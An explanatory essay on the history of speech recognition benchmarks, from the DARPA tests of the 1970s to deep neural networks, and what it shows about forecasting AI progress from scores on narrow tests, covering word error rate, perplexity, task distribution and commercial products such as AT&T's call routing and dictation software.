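# What speech recognition history shows about forecasting AI from narrow benchmarks

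## What do speech recognition tests measure, and how do forecasts use them?

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing* that leading speech recognisers around 2023 and 2024 had word error rates of 1.4% on a standard test of audiobook readings and 25.5% on recordings of four-person dinner parties, made in real homes with distant microphones.

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into written text. Dictation software, live captions, voice assistants and telephone menus depend on it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tracked its progress with scores on fixed sets of recordings, and people have used those scores to predict when machines would do useful work with speech. Some of the predictions came true and some did not. Forecasters now reason similarly from tests of AI systems that write software or solve mathematical problems, and the history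 of speech recognition is long enough to show how such reasoning turned out.

### Recordings and reference transcripts

A speech corpus is a fixed collection of recordings with reference transcripts, the written versions that count as correct. LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus behind the 1.4% figure, contains more than 1,000 hours of volunteers reading copyright-free books. Switchboard, from the early 1990s, contains 2,430 telephone conversations between strangers. CallHome, from later that decade, contains 120 half-hour calls, mostly between relatives or close friends.

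Researchers divide a corpus in two. They use the training recordings to set the recogniser's parameters and hold back the test recordings, so that the score reflects performance on speech not used to build the system. If test material leaks into the training set, the score comes out too good. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a milder version of the problem, in which a team scores successive versions of its system on the same test and keeps whatever helps. This gradually fits the system to that test, even though the team never trains on it. Careful teams therefore do their daily checking on a third set of recordings and run the real test once, or a very few times.

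These habits came late. Cole, Mariani and colleagues (1995), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Human Language Technology*, recalled that only a decade earlier research groups had tested on recordings they collected themselves, often without cleanly separating training data from test data, so their results couldn't be compared. In an abstract for *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking* (2021), the speech researcher John Makhoul traced common evaluations to a 1987 workshop run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which compared a rule-based recogniser with a trainable one on the same corpus. Researchers disagreed about which measure to use, but soon afterwards the field settled on word error rate.

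Scores also depend on how a corpus was built. LibriSpeech has an easier part, "clean", and a harder part, "other". Its makers ran an existing recogniser over all the audio, ranked the speakers by error rate, and put roughly the better half in "clean". The 1.4% is therefore a score on speakers whom an earlier system already transcribed comparatively well.

Reference transcripts involve decisions too. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, ask whether to include "uh" and whether to write "three thirty" as "3:30". These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing products. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, had one speaker read 106 messages from a script and found that the script and the words spoken differed by 4.2%. Measured against the script, Google's Gemini transcriber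 had an error rate of 6.9% on the messages read in a quiet room, and 3.9% in a mode that removes fillers and repeats and tidies the formatting. Much of that improvement presumably came from editing rather than better recognition of sounds.

### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, a program lines up its output with the reference transcript using the fewest possible edits. It then counts substitutions (S, a wrong word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an added word), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

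WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor dictates "take two tablets after the evening meal" and the recogniser produces "take ten tablets after evening meal please".

| Reference | take | two | tablets | after | the | evening | meal | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | take | ten | tablets | after | – | evening | meal | please |
| Error | | S | | | D | | | I |

That makes three errors over seven reference words, a WER of 43%. The recogniser still got five of the seven words right, or 71%, so WER is not simply the share of words it missed. The difference comes from insertions, which add to the error count but not to the number of reference words. This is also why WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the output is "it's a top", there are one substitution and two insertions over one reference word, a WER of 300%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) states that WER exceeds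 100% whenever insertions outnumber correctly recognised words. This also happens in practice, since recognisers with acceptable LibriSpeech scores have produced repetitive nonsense on unfamiliar kinds of audio, as Aksënova and colleagues note.

The tablets sentence shows a more serious limitation, which is that the measure gives every word equal weight. Dropping "the" and writing "ten" for "two" each add one seventh to the error rate, though the second error multiplies the dose by five. Jurafsky and Martin report general agreement that important words should count more, but no agreement on a weighting that would suit every use. Equal weights have survived largely because they are simple, and *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) considers this simplicity the measure's main advantage.

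How much this matters depends on how rare the important words are. Behling (2026) found in *MedWER* that medical terms made up 2.70% of the words in 57 mock doctor's consultations. A recogniser that got every medical term wrong and every other word right would have a WER of about 2.7%, which looks excellent. Real systems' errors are less concentrated in medical terms. A small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, had a WER of 19.1% on those consultations and 23.4% on the medical terms alone. On a second set with many more drug names, the figures were 23.0% and 30.8%.

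In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with faulty machine transcripts and judged whether the errors changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked those judgements poorly. For example, turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't" reverses the meaning but counts as a single substitution. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before they discussed them, so there is probably no perfect measure of harm.

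An average error rate also hides how the errors are distributed. A WER of 9% can mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one sentence in eleven missing entirely and the rest transcribed perfectly. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's transcriber and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal error rates on speech read in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, their error rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. The whispered test used only 16 messages from one speaker, so the size of that gap is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 52 points). But the pattern also appeared in a separate corpus of 107 speakers, where four systems, including Zoom's, left out between 7% and 31% of whispered words and six others left out under 2%.

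### Perplexity

A 5% error rate on strings of digits and a 5% error rate on open conversation are very different achievements. Researchers needed some way to state how hard the material was, and the usual one is perplexity: roughly, how many equally likely next words the recogniser must choose among. It comes from the language model, the component that assigns a probability to each possible sequence of words. For a test text of n words,

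perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability the language model gives to the whole text. Take a language whose only words are the ten digits, all equally likely. A string of n digits has probability (1/10)ⁿ, and raising that to the power −1/n gives exactly 10, whatever the length of the string. Now suppose zero has a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. For a string of nine zeros and a single three, the perplexity falls to about 1.7. There are still ten possible words, but the next one is rarely in doubt.

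Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the language model. On the same *Wall Street Journal* text, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, and one that used the two preceding words had 109. A large vocabulary does not by itself make a task hard. *Formal definition*, a page of the 1997 EAGLES handbook, points out that a 1,000-word task can be easier than recognising digits if the rules about which words may follow which are strict enough.

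*Performance vs. Perplexity* sets out rough figures for some of the best-known American tests:

| Test | Vocabulary | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit strings | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Resource Management (queries about naval ships) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

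Error rates generally rise with perplexity, and Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* found the relation remarkably regular when only the language model changed. The last two rows break the pattern because conversation produced twice the errors of newspaper prose, even though it is more predictable per word. Perplexity doesn't measure anything about the sound, such as mumbling, overlapping speakers or a bad line.

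### Task distribution

The task distribution of a test or a real use is the mix of cases it contains and how often each one occurs. A different mix can change a score a great deal even when the machine stays the same. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports that Whisper had a WER of 1.84% on LibriSpeech clean, which consists of audiobooks, and 14.58% on CallHome, which consists of family telephone calls. If 90% of the words in a test came from the audiobooks and 10% from the calls, the combined WER would be 3.1%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 13.3%.

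The people who design a speech test can hold at least seven things fixed:

- Vocabulary. Speakers may use only words from a known list. A recogniser of the 1990s that met an unlisted word would put a listed one in its place.
- Grammar. The rules of the task may allow only certain words after each word, which lowers perplexity.
- Speaker. The test may use one person, or one accent, or people who have already supplied samples of their voices. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which covers fourteen English accents, found wide gaps between the best and worst accents even for systems with strong averages.
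- Microphone. A headset near the mouth gives a much clearer signal than a device across the room.
- Noise. Most test recordings are quiet. Mixing noise in afterwards is a partial remedy, because people change how they speak when they are actually in a noisy place.
- Topic. Queries about ships in the Pacific draw on a narrow range of names and phrases.
- Cooperation. People who know they are addressing a machine talk more slowly and clearly. Two friends on the telephone make no such effort.

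Designers fix these for good reason, since a controlled test is easy to repeat and a change in the score has fewer possible causes. But each thing they fix may vary again in real use and cause errors. The resulting difference between performance on the test and performance in real use is called the deployment gap. LibriSpeech is an odd case because, as Aksënova and colleagues remark, hardly anyone needs a machine to transcribe audiobooks, since the text exists before the recording does.

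### From a score to a forecast

A forecast that starts from a test score and ends with machines in everyday use contains three inferences:

1. Trend: from today's score to a future score on the same test.
2. Transfer: from the score to performance on real work.
3. Adoption: from performance on real work to widespread use.

Cole and colleagues wrote in their survey that word error rates were halving every two years. The best system of 1994 had an error rate of 7.2% on sentences read from business news, so a forecaster who expected the halving to continue would have predicted 3.6% in 1996 and 0.9% in 2000. That projection assumes that the methods keep yielding improvements at the same pace and that the test has room left to register them. When scores get close to a test's ceiling, the test is saturated and no longer separates the best systems.

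How well gains on a test transfer to real work depends on how closely the test's mix of tasks resembles that work, and on how the gains were achieved. According to the same survey, systems lost considerable accuracy when moved to a new task and had to be retrained on examples of that task to recover. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) adds that a field which keeps testing on a narrow, fixed set of scenarios will favour techniques tailored to them. Score gains that come from features of the test rather than better general ability are called benchmark optimisation. Claims of human parity also require an inference from test performance to real work, since they are based on a machine matching a measured human error rate on one test.

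Adoption depends on more than accuracy. Cole and colleagues expected speech recognition to be pervasive in the world's telephone networks within a few years, partly because in many countries few telephones had touch-tone keypads, and callers without one could control an automated service only by voice. Aksënova and colleagues show why delay also matters by imagining one system with a WER of 1.5% that takes 2.5 seconds to respond and another with a WER of 1.6% that takes half as long. They observe that many buyers would sensibly choose the second.

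Each inference can fail while the other two hold. Error rates can keep falling as predicted while users notice little difference, and a machine that works well can go unsold because something cheaper does the job. Because the chances multiply, a forecaster who gives each inference an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about a 51% chance.

A predicted outcome can still happen when a link in the chain fails. When Cole and colleagues were writing, recognisers got only about half the words right in Switchboard conversations, but AT&T was already routing calls by machine, with a system that only had to pick out a few phrases such as "calling card". Somebody who had forecast commercial use from progress on conversational speech would have been right that it would happen but wrong about how. Checking a forecast properly therefore requires later scores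 on the same test, error rates measured in actual use, and figures for how many people used the product.

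## What did systems have to do to pass the tests of 1971 to 1995?

In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He predicted that machines would recognise speech only in very limited tasks until they understood it about as well as a native speaker does. The tests that American researchers ran over the next 25 years partly confirmed and partly refuted this prediction.

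### Pierce's argument

The prediction rested on the claim that people hear little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory (summarised in Furui, 2015). On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot, although the same sound reaches both. Pierce concluded that a machine without that kind of knowledge could not transcribe speech in general, and that special-purpose machines could do very little.

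Pierce also attacked how researchers worked. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a secondary history, quotes his complaint that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition work and resumed it some years later, after the Japanese telephone company NTT sent a researcher, Fumitada Itakura.

### The 1971 targets

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), launched the Speech Understanding Research project in 1971 against the advice of a national committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University recommended 1,000 words and a much easier setting. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years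 and intended to fund another five.

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the group's targets, which include all seven things a test designer can hold fixed. Cooperative speakers of General American would talk into a good microphone in a quiet room, after the system had been tuned slightly to each voice. They would use a slightly selected vocabulary, a "highly artificial syntax" and a tightly constrained task. Under those conditions, the system had to keep semantic error below 10% while running in a few times real time on a fast computer. The group gave this a "moderate chance of success" by 1976.

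Semantic error is more lenient than word error rate. The systems answered database requests, and a sentence counted as correct if the system issued the right query, even if it got some words wrong. In a late test of Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, 19% of sentences contained a recognition error but only 9% led to a wrong query.

### How Harpy met them

Another Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, did best. Its users asked for documents from a collection, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the vocabulary, the grammar and the pronunciation rules into one network, in which every complete path was a sentence the grammar allowed. Harpy then compared the incoming sound with the network from left to right, dropped any path that fell too far behind the best one, and returned the best match at the end. It usually checked only about 3% of the points in the network.

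Erman and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy grammar of seven words. It allows six sentences: "please help me", "please help us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". Without the grammar, the seven words could form 2,401 four-word strings, of which the grammar allows four. The machine never has to choose among more than two words. After "please", for example, it only has to tell "help" from "show". It can therefore recognize individual words quite poorly and still get the sentence right. But if someone says "please help everybody", it can at best return the nearest of its six sentences.

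The real grammar worked the same way on a larger scale. By one published count, an average of 33 words could follow at any point (the branching factor), instead of all 1,011. That allows roughly 43 billion seven-word requests instead of about 10²¹. The people who wrote the grammar decided in advance what speakers could say, and so supplied much of the knowledge that Pierce thought a machine would need.

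Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports a semantic error of 5% and a word error rate of 3%. Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, called the project one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. The test covered 184 sentences from five speakers, each of whom had first recorded at least 20 sentences to tune the system. According to KubeDojo, processing cost about five dollars a sentence.

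Harpy's results on strings of digits suggest how much the favourable conditions helped. Its word error rate was 2% when the team tuned it to individual voices. The rate rose to 7% across 20 speakers without that tuning, and to as much as 11% over the telephone, even though Harpy still had only ten digits to choose among.

### The dispute over the result

Erman and colleagues, who built the rival Hearsay-II, agreed that Harpy clearly met the targets. Some researchers and DARPA managers still considered the project a failure, and the agency did not fund the second five years. According to the National Research Council, people disagreed partly because nobody had settled in detail at the start how the tests would work. J. C. R. Licklider, a member of the study group, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. Others objected to the way Harpy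 had succeeded. The newsletter LIM (1993) reported an industry analyst's remark that the project's best system had virtually no linguistic capabilities.

There was also a gap in the target itself. It specified 1,000 words but put no number on the difficulty of the grammar, and the contractors chose very different ones. Erman and colleagues reprint a comparison of the final systems, including those of the research firm BBN (HWIM) and of System Development Corporation (SDC):

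| System | Task | Branching factor | Sentences tested | Speakers | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 33 | 184 | 5 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 33 and 46 | 22 | 1 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | Travel planning | 196 | 124 | 3 | 56% |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 105 | 54 | 1 | 76% |

HWIM did far worse than Harpy, but it had to choose among 196 possible words at each point (its branching factor) instead of 33, which gave a seven-word sentence about 260,000 times as many possibilities. HWIM and SDC's system also were not tuned to the speaker. These figures don't show how Harpy would have done on travel planning, or HWIM on document retrieval. Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems took the same test, and Erman and colleagues wrote that there was no agreed method for adjusting the other comparisons to account for differences between the tests. Even the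 branching factor is uncertain, since their article gives it as 10 in one place and 33 in another for what appears to be the same grammar.

A small experiment with Hearsay-II suggests that the grammar mattered more than the size of the vocabulary. With a strict grammar and 250 words, the system misunderstood 2 of 34 sentences. Expanding the vocabulary to 1,011 words raised the errors from 2 to 4, while loosening the grammar with the original 250 words raised them from 2 to 7. The counts are tiny, but IBM researchers reached a similar view in 1983, when they called vocabulary size alone "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty and recommended perplexity instead.

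Dennis Klatt, who published the standard review of the finished systems in 1977, had sat on the 1971 study group. So had Reddy, a colleague of Newell's at Carnegie Mellon. Some of the people who set the target therefore also worked to meet it or assessed the outcome. Nothing suggests that they cheated, but the overlap gave a sceptical sponsor some reason to want a different arrangement next time.

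### The shared tests

DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand. From the late 1980s the agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular evaluations in which every team received the same material.

In the first widely used test, Resource Management, people read aloud sentences such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications". The vocabulary was about 1,000 words, as it had been for Harpy, but systems were no longer tuned to each speaker and had to recognise people they had never heard. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) credits Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx of 1987 as the first system to manage this. In the Air Travel Information System task (ATIS), people asked about flights in their own words. The next test used prose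 from the *Wall Street Journal*, and later from other business publications. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) explains that work had concentrated on Resource Management and ATIS until planners designed this corpus, which had a large vocabulary and high perplexity. Switchboard then required systems to recognise unscripted telephone conversations between people, recorded without a good microphone.

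The table draws mainly on Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997). The air travel figures and the 15% for newspaper prose are the rough ones given earlier, not results from a particular year.

| Test | Speaking style | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Early WER | Later WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read queries | 1,000 | 60 | about 20% | 3.6% (1991) |
| ATIS | Spontaneous questions to a machine | 1,800 | 12 | – | about 4% |
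| *Wall Street Journal* and business news | Read prose | 5,000 to unlimited | 45–160 | about 15% | 6.6% (1995) |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversation | 2,000 to unlimited | 80–150 | about 67% | about 40% (1996) |

The word error rate on Resource Management fell by more than four fifths in about four years. It was several times higher when the material changed to newspaper prose, fell by about half, and then jumped to 67% on Switchboard, even for a recogniser that was among the best of its time on the *Wall Street Journal* test. Error rates had also risen between Harpy and Resource Management, from 3% in 1976 to around 20% in the late 1980s. The vocabulary was about the same size, but the later systems had a harder task, and they were better systems. A single trend line through the best score of each period would have wrongly suggested that the technology was getting worse.

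The resets were partly deliberate. Organisers introduced a harder test when the old one had become easy, so each downward curve stopped soon after reaching low values. A forecaster could extend the curve for Resource Management with fair success but learn almost nothing from it about the first score on Switchboard.

Perplexity, which does not account for sound, would not have predicted that jump. Spontaneous speech alone does not explain it either. People also spoke spontaneously in ATIS, though to a machine and about one narrow topic, and errors there were about as low as on Resource Management.

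Since several conditions changed from one test to the next, the jumps don't reveal what each constraint was worth. Lippmann collected some comparisons that come closer:

- Grammar. On Resource Management, the error rate was 3.6% when the recogniser knew which words could follow which, and 17% when it treated all 1,000 words as equally likely.
- Microphone. In the 1995 business news test, the best system's error rate went from 6.6% with a microphone close to the mouth to roughly 24% with a cheap one, even after extensive adaptation.
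- Speaking style. In an experiment by Mitch Weintraub, people held conversations like those in Switchboard and later read the transcripts aloud. The error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read from the page.

Weintraub's result isolates the effect of casual delivery because the words and the topic stayed the same. Casual delivery accounted for nearly half the errors, and earlier tests built on read speech could not have measured its effect.

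The grammar result also bears on Pierce's argument. In a test of human hearing, three listeners heard sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They got 2% of the words wrong, against the machine's 17% without a grammar. So people can recognise clear speech very well with little context, while the machine depended heavily on it. This doesn't refute Pierce's train example, because the listeners heard careful speech in quiet conditions. In another experiment, which used clips of real conversation, listeners missed about 45% of the words in 0.3-second clips but only 5% in two-second clips.

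By 1995, Pierce's prediction had failed for read speech. Machines with no understanding of business were transcribing business news, with no limit on vocabulary, at an error rate of 6.6%, using statistics on which words tend to follow one another. The prediction was holding up much better for conversation, where machines got around 40% of the words wrong and human transcribers about 4%.

### What the shared tests achieved and what they hid

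Testing systems on the same recordings with the same measure settled the kind of argument that had followed Harpy. A sponsor could see which system was better on a given task, and a team that lost could find out why. According to the National Research Council, participants quickly adopted whatever had worked best, and those techniques soon reached products. The participants included groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. The tests also gave DARPA evidence of progress to justify further spending, which continued well into the late 1990s. In an abstract for *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking*, the linguist Mark Liberman credits this method with allowing decades of gradual improvement before the technology could pay for itself. The tests were a fairly good answer to Pierce's complaint that nobody was learning anything reliable.

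The scores were a less reliable guide to what any one machine could do. Lippmann took the best result on each corpus and warned that no single recogniser could have achieved them all. Teams tuned the vocabulary, grammar and training conditions to each test.

Shared tests may also have narrowed the research. The National Research Council raises this possibility and notes that critics saw the tests as a retreat from basic research at DARPA. Dragon, one of the earlier project's lesser-known systems, illustrates the risk. James Baker built it at Carnegie Mellon using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that represents speech as a chain of unseen states and estimates the probability of each step from data. Dragon was more accurate than the first Hearsay but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network, discarded the probabilities for moving from one state to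 the next, and won in 1976. But Sphinx and the other leading systems of the next generation went back to hidden Markov models. The 1976 results correctly identified the best system for that task but were little help in predicting which method would work on the harder ones.

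## When did results on narrow tests lead to working products?

By 2000, a machine that recognised five phrases was saving AT&T more than $300 million a year, according to Cox, Kamm and colleagues (2000) in *Speech and Language Processing for Next-Millennium Communications Services*. Pierce had expected very little from such special-purpose recognisers. Dictation software and deep neural networks also went from narrow tests into everyday products, though what carried over from test to product differed each time.

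### Operator calls at AT&T

In the 1980s, an American who wanted the other party to pay for a long-distance call usually had to ask an operator. In 1985 AT&T began studying whether a machine could identify the kind of call a person wanted. The caller would hear a prompt and answer "collect", "calling card", "person-to-person", "third number" or "operator". AT&T could choose the vocabulary and the topic, but not the speaker, the telephone or the noise in the room.

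Callers also didn't always say only what they were asked to say. *Speech recognition employing key word modeling and non-key word modeling*, a patent by Lee, Rabiner and Wilpon, describes a large trial with real customers at an exchange in Hayward, California. The prompt asked callers to say only one of five commands. 82% of callers used a command, but only 65% said it on its own. The other 17% added other words or sounds, as in "Um? Gee, ok I'd like to place a calling-card call". Most recognisers of the time were designed for input containing only listed words and silence, so even one that scored perfectly on recordings of single words would have handled only about two thirds of these callers.

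AT&T's answer was word spotting, in which the recogniser picks out a few key words from whatever else the caller says. Its engineers built a hidden Markov model for each command and a general model for everything else, including other words, hesitations and line noise. The grammar allowed any amount of other sound before and after a command. When a caller said "I want to make a collect call please", the recogniser compared different ways of dividing the sound among its models. The best fit assigned one stretch to "collect" and the rest to the general model, so the recogniser did not have to identify words like "want" or "please". Lee and colleagues found that a single general model did almost as well as several, and that they could train it without anyone marking where the extra words began and ended.

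*Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models* (Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues, 1990) reported laboratory tests in which the method recognised 99.3% of commands spoken alone and 95.1% of those inside other speech. At those rates, with Hayward's mix of callers, it would recognise the commands of about 98.4% of the callers who used one. Better recognition could not have helped the 18% of all callers who never said a command.

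AT&T then ran field trials in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville during 1991 and 1992. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) reports that the system completed about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation. In March 1992 the company announced that it would replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators, up to a third of its operators. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992) quotes a consultant, Lauren Weinstein, who said that "tests are limited situations" and expected real callers to be confused.

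Weinstein's worry was reasonable. *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech* (Poza, de la Torre et al., 1991) reported that recognition rates in a public trial in Spain were well below those in the laboratory, mainly because callers spoke in sentences when the system needed single words. But AT&T had run into the same problem in Hayward and redesigned its recogniser to handle it. Its later trials also used real customers making real calls, so the kinds of calls probably changed little when the service expanded. Mistakes also did little harm, because a caller could say "operator" at any time, and a person came on the line if the caller seemed to be having trouble.

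Wilpon cites an estimate that the service would be automating over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. Cox and colleagues later reported 1.3 billion recognition attempts a year, with a word error rate of 0.3%. One call can involve several attempts, so the two counts are not directly comparable. These are AT&T's own figures, and an error rate that low probably leaves out callers whom the machine passed to an operator.

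A small vocabulary did not guarantee this kind of success. The telephone company NYNEX asked callers to say the number they had just dialled, which required only the digits. Yashchin and Ortel (1991), in *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, examined 881 responses that contained only digits. The recogniser got 85% of the digits right but only 49% of the complete numbers, because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. To choose a billing method, it needed to get only one word right.

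Rabiner made the same point about credit cards in *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*. If a recogniser gets each digit wrong 0.5% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get about 8% of 16-digit numbers wrong. Rabiner thought that anyone who built such a service before reaching that level would fail. AT&T's own card service had done better by 1999, when it automated about 60 million calls. Cox and colleagues report that it recognised over 97% of complete numbers, and almost all of them after checking the results against a list of existing accounts. The list worked somewhat like Harpy's grammar, because it ruled out most wrong answers in advance.

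### Dictation software

Dragon NaturallySpeaking and IBM's ViaVoice, both released in 1997, let people dictate to an ordinary desktop computer without pausing between words, which earlier programs had required them to do. Much as in the newspaper dictation tests, one cooperative person spoke prose into a microphone close to the mouth. Buyers also read aloud to the program first so that it could adapt to their voice.

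Working products depended on more than top scores in research tests. Dragon's developers wanted the best recognition that would run in real time on desktop computers of the time. Baker, who led the 15 years of development, writes with Huang and Reddy that Dragon stood out for simpler algorithms that performed well for their cost, not for a lower error rate. The programs also learned new words as people corrected them. *Evaluating the Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Word Accuracy*, a thesis, found that accuracy improved as users spent more time correcting errors.

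*Usage, performance, and satisfaction outcomes for experienced users of automatic speech recognition* (Koester, 2004) reports that in earlier experiments, people without disabilities reached 94% accuracy after about 20 hours of use. The 1995 business news test would have suggested a similar figure, since its best system had an error rate of 6.6%. The match is partly luck, because the speakers and machines were different and Koester's measure of accuracy doesn't count inserted words. Still, the test gave a fair idea of what a practised user could expect under similar conditions.

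Many users did worse. American Medical News (2004) reported that vendors had at first claimed accuracy in the 90% range, but most people got the low to mid 80s. Among Koester's own participants, 24 people with physical disabilities who mostly used NaturallySpeaking, accuracy ranged from 72% to 94%. In medicine, *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* gives 98.5% as the highest average accuracy for any recogniser it covered, compared with 99.6% for human transcription.

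Even 94% accuracy did not make dictation fast. In the experiments that Koester reviewed, people produced 25 to 30 finished words a minute, generally fewer than with a keyboard and mouse, though many of them were already skilled typists. Human Factors International, a consultancy, summarises an IBM experiment in which the fastest users spoke 107 words a minute and ended up with about 25 once they had corrected the errors. The time needed for each finished word is roughly

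time per word = speaking time + (error rate × time per correction)

At 107 words a minute, speaking a word takes 0.56 seconds. At 25 finished words a minute, each word takes 2.4 seconds, so corrections took more than three quarters of the time. If 6% of the words were wrong, each error took about 31 seconds to find and fix. The 31-second figure is a rough estimate because the speed and accuracy figures come from different summaries.

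A typist who manages 40 words a minute needs 1.5 seconds per word. If each correction took 31 seconds, dictation would match that speed only if the error rate fell to about 3%. With 10-second corrections, dictation would be faster even at a 6% error rate, at about 52 words a minute. In the IBM experiment, people who fixed errors with a keyboard and mouse finished almost three times as many words a minute as those who used only their voices. Participants also said they were much less sure of noticing a recognition error than a typing error, which meant more proofreading. Word error rate doesn't measure the time spent correcting errors or looking for them.

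Composing new text by voice was slower still. *How productivity improves in hands-free continuous dictation tasks* cites speeds of 8 to 15 words a minute, compared with 125 to 150 in ordinary speech.

So people could buy a program and dictate a letter to it, but a competent typist had little reason to switch. Cox and colleagues wrote that companies were selling millions of copies a year, about as many as the most popular computer games. But sales are a poor guide to how much people used the programs. Among Koester's participants who had another way of operating a computer, 48% used speech for a quarter or less of their computer tasks and 37% used it for more than half, even though they had unusually good reasons to prefer it. They valued speech most for reducing pain and fatigue, and the 18 who tried both methods entered text no faster by voice on average.

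How many people adopt a recogniser also depends on their alternatives. NTT's telephone banking service, which opened in Japan in 1981, recognised only 16 words, with 96.5% accuracy. Wilpon still considers speech essential to its success, because more than 80% of Japanese telephones then had rotary dials rather than keypads. On smartphones, the alternative to dictation was typing on a small screen. Foley, Casiez and Vogel cite an experiment in which people transcribed short phrases nearly 200% faster by speech than by typing on a phone. In their own experiment, speech was also faster when people composed their own text, but by a smaller margin.

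Voice dialling shows that high accuracy isn't enough to get people to use a product, even for a very simple task. Several American companies offered services that let customers place a call by saying a name. Most of the services recognised names with more than 95% accuracy, but few people used them. Cox and colleagues say this was because each service worked in only one setting, such as calls from home or from a mobile phone, so customers had no reason to change their habits.

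### Deep neural networks

In the third case, a new method reduced errors on one test after another and then in a product, even though the error rates differed greatly. The part of the recogniser that changed helps explain why.

Every 10 milliseconds, a typical recogniser takes a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long and turns it into a list of numbers. Its acoustic model estimates how well those numbers fit each possible speech sound. The recogniser combines these estimates with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to find the most probable sequence of words. Until about 2010, the leading systems made the acoustic estimates with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a sum of bell curves. A deep neural network, which passes the numbers through many layers of simple calculations learned from examples, could replace the Gaussian mixtures while the rest of the recogniser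 stayed the same. Huang, Baker and Reddy consider this a major advantage because researchers could keep using decades of earlier work on the other components.

In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton reported gains from deep neural networks on TIMIT, a small corpus of sentences read aloud. Researchers use it to test recognition of individual speech sounds instead of words. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported gains on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations. A 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues from four laboratories added evidence from voice search, where people speak a query into a phone.

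Nobody could have calculated the error rate for voice search from the TIMIT score. The TIMIT score counted errors in individual speech sounds, and a recogniser can get a sound wrong but still get the word right with help from the language model. The recordings, vocabularies and speaking styles also differed. But these systems all had to estimate which speech sounds matched a slice of audio, so a better method for doing that could help all of them.

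A relative error reduction expresses such a gain as a share of the previous errors. At mid-1990s error rates, a new method that removed a quarter of the errors would take business news from 6.6% to about 5% and Switchboard from 40% to 30%. A forecaster who predicted that a quarter of the errors would disappear would be right about both, while one who assumed that conversation would have the same error rate as newspaper prose would be wrong by a factor of six, both before and after the improvement.

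Relative gains do not always carry over in full, because a recogniser makes errors for several reasons and a better acoustic model removes only some of them. As a simplification,

overall reduction = share of errors due to the component × fraction of those errors removed

If poor acoustic estimates cause 80% of the errors on a test and a new method removes 40% of those, the error rate falls by 32%. If poor acoustic estimates cause only half the errors in real use, the same improvement reduces the error rate by 20%. The other half of the errors might come from unfamiliar names or from people talking over one another.

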